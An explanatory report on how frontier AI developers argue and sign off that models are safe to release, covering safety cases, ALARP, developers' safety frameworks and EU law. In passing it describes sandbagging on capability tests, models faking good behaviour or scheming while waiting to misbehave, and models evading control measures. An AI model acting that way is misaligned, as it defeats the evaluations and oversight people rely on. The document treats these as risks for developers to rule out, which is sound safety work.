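# Safety cases and launch sign-off at frontier AI developers

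## What safety cases and release sign-offs are

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, oil platforms and aircraft, usually to inform a decision about whether the system may start operating. In recent years, researchers and some companies have applied the idea to frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. Developers of these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to judge before each release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The sign-off is the recorded approval to go ahead, given by a named person or body.

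Suppose a town wants to open a new footbridge. Its engineers argue that the bridge will carry 400 people at once in any wind the valley is likely to see, provided that no vehicle drives onto it. This argument and the calculations and load tests that support it make up the safety case. The claim has to include the setting because the evidence doesn't show that the bridge could hold a delivery van. Railings, a weight limit and a yearly inspection are safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance of harm or its size. A festival crowd might still ignore the weight limit, and the risk that remains despite the safeguards is the residual risk. It becomes an accepted risk, though no smaller, only when the town's chief engineer learns of it, decides that the town can bear it and signs the opening order.

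*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. Test results or a checklist of good practice are therefore not a safety case on their own, because they don't explain why they are enough to show that the system is safe. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in a standard notation.

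### From British reactors to the North Sea

In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire and burned for hours. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first nuclear installations act and to a nuclear inspectorate. A fuller act followed in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped the construction of reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector disliked the design of the boilers, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. The electricity utility, alarmed that inspectors might demand such changes late in a project, began to submit a preliminary safety report before construction.

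The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after a worse accident. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, set off fires that destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised the findings to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that failures of communication and weak management control lay behind the explosion. A court had fined Occidental over an earlier accident in which its permit-to-work system, the paperwork that controls who may work on which equipment, broke down. Wakeham's department identified possible failings in the same system as an element in the 1988 disaster. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found individual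 faults, but nobody had given enough attention to auditing how the company managed safety.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The central one was that each operator should submit a safety case for each installation, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Cullen also recommended that new regulations mostly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them.

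Two older British rules, quoted in Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), show the difference between prescription and goal-setting. Under 1965 regulations, nobody could use a power press after resetting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. This rule is prescriptive because the lawmaker chose the measure. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal instead. It required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case regime builds on goal-setting. The operator identifies the hazards and describes its own controls, and the regulator challenges the description. Once the regulator accepts it, running the plant in any other way is an offence. Although the operator in effect writes the rules that bind it, Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian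 government, does not call this self-regulation, because in his account it works only under a competent and independent regulator that can forbid the activity.

Operators know their plants better than any inspector can, and having to write a safety case makes them examine those plants for hazards. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1970s platform to which the owner had later connected an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

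From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated the industry's costs to the end of that year at £1.2 to £1.4 billion and reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. However, HSE was judging its own regime, and it took its risk figures from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. In the accompanying survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten said the main influence had been Cullen's report. More broadly, Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

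### As low as reasonably practicable

The British standard for "safe enough" is that the operator must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE says was about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave a measure out only by showing that the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

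The test deliberately favours safety. Suppose a new valve costs £1.5 million and averts harm worth £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the operator may still have to fit it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. For cases in between, HSE offers no formula, only the principle that the greater the risk, the further costs must exceed benefits before an operator can reject a measure. In most cases inspectors check whether the operator follows recognised good practice instead of weighing costs against benefits. They return to first principles where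 the technology is too new or too complex for good practice to settle the matter. ALARP does not mean zero risk. HSE's guide states that some harm will occur even where every operator complies, and that only stopping the activity would remove the risk altogether.

The obvious alternative to ALARP is a fixed ceiling on risk. In an illustrative safety case for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer below such a ceiling could stop adding safeguards, whereas ALARP would require it to consider the next one too. To apply the ceiling, the developer would also need to estimate a probability that nobody yet knows how to calculate with much confidence for a new kind of system.

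### Safety frameworks and thresholds

AI developers adopted company-wide policies before they made arguments about individual models. These policies, called safety frameworks, are published and set out which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what must be in place before it proceeds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of that December.

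Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies the standard.

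A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl and colleagues point out that following the framework is not enough to make a safety case. The developer also has to argue that the framework's thresholds are set correctly, so that a model below them is safe to release. The public usually sees a system card, which the developer issues at release to report on a model's tests, safeguards and known problems. A system card can contain much of the evidence for a safety case without arguing that the system is safe.

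### One release, step by step

Companies differ in the details and the steps overlap, but a release runs roughly in this order.

1. Training. Someone decides to start the training run. Tests on unfinished versions can warn that the model is nearing a threshold, and METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions under which the developer must halt development.
2. Internal deployment. The developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, whether or not the public ever will. Opening that access is a decision in its own right.
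3. Evaluation. Testers try to draw out the most dangerous things that the model can do, and write up what they find.
4. Determination. Someone compares the results with the thresholds, decides whether the model has crossed one, and records the answer. In the process that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes, a crossed threshold sets off a second assessment. The developer applies safeguards, tests how well they hold up against people trying to get round them, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable.
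5. Recommendation. Safety staff or an internal committee advise the company to release, to release with conditions or to wait. The advice is a document, and a developer that writes a safety case for the release needs it by this point.
6. Approval. An executive or a body with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk or refuses it. This is the sign-off.
7. Publication. The model goes out, and the developer issues the system card with it.
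8. Monitoring. The developer watches for misuse and for abilities that the tests missed, and decides whether to tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. The safety case can expire in the meantime. The illustrative one by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that users build around the model, and once users have gone past that allowance the developer must write a new case.

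Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases concentrates the argument on the sixth step. In older industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the plant closes. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not merely because no test flight crashed. The comparison is fair up to a point, but engineers understand why an engine holds together far better than anyone understands why a large model behaves as it does. This is partly why AI developers rely on testing.

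### No licence behind the signature

In Britain, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), ONR specialists assess the operator's safety case, and ONR can set hold points that the operator may not pass without its permission. It can also order a shutdown. By contrast, most AI developers test their own models, write their own safety arguments and approve their own releases. Outsiders may review the work, but developers seldom need their consent to proceed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each developer writes its own.

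Governments have occasionally intervened. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June and resumed on 1 July. The order was based on export controls and came after Anthropic had itself decided to release the models, so it did not work as a licence.

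The draft bill that Anthropic has since put to members of Congress would not create one either. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The government would have to prove that the model was dangerous, unlike in nuclear regulation, where the operator has to prove that its reactor is safe. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* also reports that the bill would make independent evaluation compulsory, and that the administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight.

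Britain has licensed nuclear reactors for more than sixty years but has no comparable power over AI models. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release only if developers provide them. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its next models to test. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed what Britain lacks, including a legal right of access to models, safety evidence before release and the power to stop a release.

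## How a safety case is argued and tested

Most AI developers approve their own releases, so much depends on how well they argue that a model is safe. Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model does not give novices meaningful help with serious cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to structure this kind of argument. A simplified version of the template has one main claim, three sub-claims and the evidence for them.

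### A small case about cyberattacks

The developer begins by making the main claim precise enough to check. It might define a novice as someone with no technical expertise, a serious attack as one on critical infrastructure such as a power grid, and meaningful help as enough to raise a novice to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer also has to state how it will release the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, the argument has to cover whatever people may later do with their copies, because the developer can't withdraw them.

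The main claim then depends on three sub-claims, all of which have to be true:

1. The developer has found the easiest ways for a novice to carry out a serious attack with the model's help.
2. A model that could give such help would reach a certain score on the developer's tests.
3. The model stays below that score even when testers get its best performance out of it.

To find the easiest attacks, the developer draws up a list of threat models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One might describe a novice who finds and exploits security holes in a power company's software. The developer can leave harder attacks off the list, since a model that can't help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer can cite published research and ask outside experts to check the list. But governments keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest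 working with national cybersecurity authorities.

Letting a model attack a real power company would be too dangerous a test, so testers use safer stand-ins called proxy tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. It either finds the string or doesn't, which makes scoring easy. The score is meaningful only when compared with people's scores. Suppose that novices with only a search engine solve 4 of 40 challenges and apprentices solve 16. The developer could set the threshold at 16, and a model that solves 7 would fall well short. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers in a study may not have a real attacker's motives.

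A score of 7 also means little if the testers made a half-hearted attempt at elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance. Testers rewrite their instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work through many steps, and train it further on examples of solved challenges. Goemans and colleagues want them to continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more effort brings little improvement. Elicitation is hard to finish because a single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try the right thing.

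A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models then available were very unlikely to be able to do this. Training a model on solved challenges gives some protection because it pushes the model to use a skill it may be hiding.

None of these tests covers kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose that the developer watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. But they acknowledge that harm could spread faster than anyone notices it, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product.

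### Drawing the argument

The argument in a safety case is usually drawn as a tree, with the main claim at the top. Goemans and colleagues use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim or one claim to another. One kind of argument is decomposition, such as splitting the main claim into three sub-claims. Another is substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, "the model is bad at finding security holes" might become "the model fails these challenges". Each step needs a side-claim to justify it, in this case that the challenges resemble real attacks. Writing the side-claim down shows reviewers which assumption to question.

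Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the main alternative to CAE. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, an argument a strategy, and a piece of evidence a solution. GSN also has separate symbols for context (the model runs only on the developer's servers), assumptions (no easy attack is missing from the list) and justifications (why the mark is 16). Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it simpler.

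A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. For example, the developer may have designed its tests on the assumption that models can't hack, and then cite the results as evidence that its model can't. Or the word "help" may have a narrower meaning in the test report than in the main claim.

### Looking for reasons to doubt it

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a novice uses the model to break into a realistic copy of a power company's network. An undermining defeater is a flaw in the evidence, such as the model's web browser repeatedly crashing during the tests. An undercutting defeater is a reason that accurate evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the model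 may really have solved only 7 challenges, but attacking a power grid may require quite different skills.

Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters for their own template. One is that testers may choose tasks that the model is bad at, because their company wants to release it. Another is that a hostile state may have better training examples than the testers had, and so get better performance from the model.

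Barrett and colleagues apply a method called Assurance 2.0. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the main one. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence or address it by changing the model or the argument. If the remaining doubt is minor, the developer can instead record it as a residual risk that someone must explicitly accept. The people who wrote the case look for defeaters first, followed by colleagues who had no part in writing it, and then outsiders.

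Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold. They asked a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as economists, policy analysts and other experts. The copies could revise their estimates over up to five rounds after seeing a summary of the others' answers. The panel's estimates were 66% that testers would bias the tasks under pressure and 19% that a model would scheme and get past the extra training. Repeated runs produced similar figures, but agreement between copies of one model shows only that the method is repeatable. In a trial on 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were more accurate than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus, though forecasting world events is rather different from judging how a company's testers will behave.

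### Adding up the doubts

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that the list of threat models is complete, 90% confident that the tests would reveal a dangerous model, and 90% confident in the elicitation. If the doubts are independent of one another, the reviewers can multiply:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The reviewers' confidence in the main claim is about 77%, lower than for any of its sub-claims. This figure assumes that the doubts about the sub-claims are independent, which they may not be. If one rushed team did all the work, for example, a mistake in one place makes mistakes elsewhere more likely. The reviewers can avoid this assumption by adding the doubts of 5%, 10% and 10%. The total is 25%, so confidence is at least 75% however the doubts are related. It is that low only if no two sub-claims ever fail together. If the failures overlap as much as possible, confidence could be as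 high as 90%, the figure for the weakest sub-claims.

Barrett and colleagues ran both calculations on part of a case about new kinds of cyberattack. In their example, the developer promises to detect any such attack within one day, update the safety case within five, and take the model offline within one more. They assumed confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in these promises and added figures for the four side-claims that connect them. Multiplying gave about 20%. Adding the doubts gave a total above 100%, which guarantees no confidence at all. To be 95% confident overall, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. (They say that the lower bound from adding doubts assumes independence, but it doesn't.)

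Methods that put a figure on confidence in a safety case penalise thoroughness. Each sub-claim adds some doubt, so a developer that states ten assumptions gets a lower figure than one that states two and leaves the rest unsaid. A developer can also raise the figure by making a weaker claim, such as that damage above a certain sum is unlikely, rather than that there is no risk.

A different kind of evidence for the same claim raises confidence more than repeating a test does. Suppose automated tests have left reviewers 80% confident that a model is harmless, and the testers run them again. A harmless model would pass again 99% of the time. A dangerous model that passed once would probably pass again too, say 95% of the time, so a second pass raises confidence only to 81%. Suppose the testers instead ask novices to attempt the challenges with the model's help. If a harmless model would pass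 this study 95% of the time and a dangerous one only 30% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 93%.

In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of stating confidence as a number, and one had a positive view. The designers of Assurance 2.0 themselves advise using the numbers to compare versions of an argument or to decide where it needs work. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical risk limit. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposes putting the reasons to believe the evidence in a separate confidence argument, so that reviewers can find the weak points without having to pick them out of the main safety argument.

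### When the model is no longer weak

The cyber case works only for a model that is too weak to do the harm in question. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and describes three alternatives. It compares the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says it is safe (deference).

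In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm without restrictions such as monitoring, but argues that these restrictions will prevent it.

A trustworthiness argument is about how the model behaves, regardless of what it can do. The developer tests the model in many situations, finds that it follows the rules, and argues that it will keep following them after release. This is hard to show because users will together put far more effort than the testers did into finding ways around the rules, and will also send rare requests that never came up in testing.

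A clean test record proves little about rare failures. Suppose testers try 300 requests, chosen independently and at random from the kind that users will send, and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. But a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same bound, so testers would need about three million clean trials to get it down to one in a million. Even those trials would provide little evidence about deliberate misuse, since attackers don't choose their requests at random.

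A capable model might also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to rule this out. The developer could show that the model isn't faking good behaviour, or could read from its internal workings whether it represents its own actions as harmful. They think both will probably need fundamental research advances.

In a deference argument, the developer relies on another AI system to judge whether the model is safe. This might make sense once models are too complex for people to assess and AI advisers judge at least as well as human experts. But the developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser, so it would face much the same problem again.

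Inability arguments weaken most as models become more capable. Once a model can help with serious cyberattacks, its developer can't truthfully claim that it is unable to. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but of little use for much more powerful systems. They think a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Control arguments also weaken if models get better at evading restrictions. Trustworthiness arguments don't depend on the model being weak, although a more capable model may be better at deceiving its testers. Of the four types of argument, only deference requires very capable AI.

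Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue first from inability, then from control, trustworthiness and eventually deference. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans for safety case research, it considered capability tests sufficient for some severe risks from the models of the time, such as irreversible loss of human control. It did not expect this to last, so it planned to sketch arguments for more advanced models.

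### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case can become outdated when users build better tools. With new software, the model in the cyber example might solve 20 challenges instead of 7, which would put it above the threshold. Companies that build products on another firm's model have even less control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that the supplier may change the model without telling them.

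Researchers have therefore proposed dynamic safety cases, which link claims to live measurements. Lee and colleagues outline software that would update the case after each round of tests and keep every approved version for auditors to compare. In the cyber example, the developer could repeat the 40 challenges every month with the best public tools, and the software would flag the claim once the score reached 16. Someone at the company would still have to act on the warning. Clymer and colleagues would limit each case to a fixed period and let outside auditors cancel approval early if new evidence contradicted the case.

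Updating works less well for unfamiliar attacks. Nobody can foresee what these will be, so the developer promises to monitor for them. Barrett and colleagues point out that if monitoring might miss some, somebody has to estimate how much harm those could do, which nobody can foresee either. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on predicting each danger.

### Objections and replies

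Nancy Leveson of MIT is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. One of her objections, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). An AI developer might, without meaning to deceive anyone, choose hacking challenges that don't bring out the model's real skills. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Some people who work on safety cases consider the objection credible, including Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020).

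The usual remedy for a one-sided safety case is to have someone else argue the opposite side. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a court, where the defence lawyer can be one-sided because the prosecutor is too. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write a "risk case", an argument that the model is dangerous, which the decision-maker would read alongside the safety case. They also want regulators to fund these experts, so that at least as much effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Experts with one week to prepare and little access to the evidence would not balance a well-staffed team at the developer.

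It's hard to know how well such reviews work. Barrett and colleagues mention that outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered it might launch by accident, but one success doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. Researchers could measure that by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find, but Barrett and colleagues rely on practitioners' accounts. Habli and colleagues looked for broader evidence that safety cases work, but the main study they found drew only on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives, such as detailed technical standards, and in what circumstances.

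Leveson (2011) also wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a bold statement in a review of her paper. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules.

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan, and Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated. According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, his report, the Nimrod Review (2009), cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. He described a "culture of paper safety" that came at the expense of real safety. People can spend so long arguing on paper that a system is safe that they do little to make it safe. The finished document may then reassure managers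 who would otherwise have checked the system themselves.

Haddon-Cave proposed turning safety cases into risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both, but Feakins and colleagues point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar complaint. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is largely a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that he is objecting to the thinner version that AI researchers have adopted.

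This also bears on another of Leveson's objections, that engineers write safety cases after the system already exists. Habli and colleagues rejected as a false premise the idea that safety cases only come at the end of development. But Habli also co-wrote the paper with Feakins, which faults AI researchers for concentrating on the release decision. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues had justified using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in older industries. Feakins and colleagues answer that this record is irrelevant if the AI version leaves out the methods behind it.

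One of these methods is the hazard log, a running list of dangers the organisation must deal with. Another is a fixed order of work, in which engineers try to remove a hazard, then reduce the risk from whatever they can't remove, and finally ask a named "risk owner" to accept or refuse the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about biological weapons from the science in its training data. The developer can't filter out all of that science, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards because the training is imperfect. The risk owner might also have to accept a side effect, such as a model learning to flatter its users.

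Some of Feakins and colleagues' other criticisms are easier to answer. They object that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but give no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues have since supplied possible steps, with deadlines of one, five and one days. Feakins and colleagues also reject Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards where possible, because safety cases exist to give operators flexibility. But an outsider can check a fixed standard more easily, which is useful when the operator also approves the release.

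The complaint that the template is used too late is harder to dismiss. Goemans and colleagues wrote it for release decisions, though they acknowledge that assurance before training matters too. By the time a developer uses it, the model exists and the developer has already decided what to leave in the training data.

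## What developers write down before a release

Developers rarely publish a complete safety case when they release a model. They usually spread its parts over several documents, including reports for the people who approve the release, a report for regulators and a system card for the public. Outsiders see many of the test results but less of the developer's reasoning for accepting the remaining risk.

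### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for two internal reports. For the first, the Capabilities Report, staff run automated tests on every model covered by the framework. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The report gives the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the committee is unsure, it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as a laboratory study of whether the model helps people with biology.

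A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. The staff who write it have to identify the ways the release could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They also report how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and the limits of the evidence. If the danger is a novice making a known biological weapon, for example, they might claim that the model refuses to help even when users try to trick it. They might add that monitors would catch anyone who got past the refusals, or that only trusted people have access.

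The framework suggests different claims for a model that might cause harm of its own accord. OpenAI could argue that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage. These are the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments from the research on safety cases, so the Safeguards Report is the closest thing to a safety case in the Preparedness Framework. A later release needs a new Safeguards Report only if it could create risks that an existing report doesn't address, for instance because customers can now train the model further.

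The weak point is the standard the report has to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but the framework does not specify a probability or how confident the committee must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, concludes that without a stated level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment.

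The committee's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, and employees can ask for a summary. The public gets the system card. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is past the "High" threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish information about safeguards. It may shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property.

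Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new framework sets a lower bar for serious risk, namely a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of danger for each kind except manipulation, for which it has not yet developed tiers.

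Under this second framework, OpenAI also has to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It does not promise to list those conditions in the system card. The results of the risk assessment go into a Model Report, and OpenAI publishes "details" of the assessment in system cards or elsewhere.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development.

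### Anthropic

Anthropic writes a system card for each major model. The card covers tests of dangerous abilities, the safeguards against misuse, and how the model behaved when it had a chance to deceive people or work against its instructions. Anthropic also had capability and safeguards reports before OpenAI did, and OpenAI acknowledges the similarity in a footnote.

In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which introduced the Risk Report. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a Risk Report covers the overall risk from Anthropic's models. It explains how the models might cause harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent that harm and how much risk Anthropic thinks is left. A Risk Report therefore resembles a safety case more than a system card does, but anyone who wants to know why a particular release was acceptable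 may have to read both. Anthropic can leave sensitive passages out of the public version.

Anthropic also has a second framework for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive.

Both companies therefore have a broad voluntary policy and a separate document for the law. California's SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under that law, so breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy may carry no penalty. However, the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

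### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind publishes a model card, a short document on what a model is for, how Google trained it and how it performed. For its most capable models it adds a Frontier Safety Framework report, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. For each dangerous ability, this report states whether the model has reached a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold. If it has, the framework calls for an internal review of a safety case before release. The public can read the card and the report but not the safety case.

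Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Meta (version 1.1, July 2025), xAI (August 2025) and Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025). Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Google DeepMind's covered all four kinds of risk they looked for, but it often leaves the company free to decide later what to do.

Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to how a model might cause them. One such outcome is an automated attack that takes over a company network protected by the best current security. This gives Meta's evaluators a specific danger to test for, much like the threat models in a safety case. xAI also describes how harm might occur, but it scored 5% for its plans to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve companies.

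### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

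A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks. It must also describe how the company intends the model to behave, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

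Most importantly, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company to justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's second framework repeats this requirement almost word for word. The Code also expects companies to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing. But companies send the full report to the AI Office, so the public may never see the justification.

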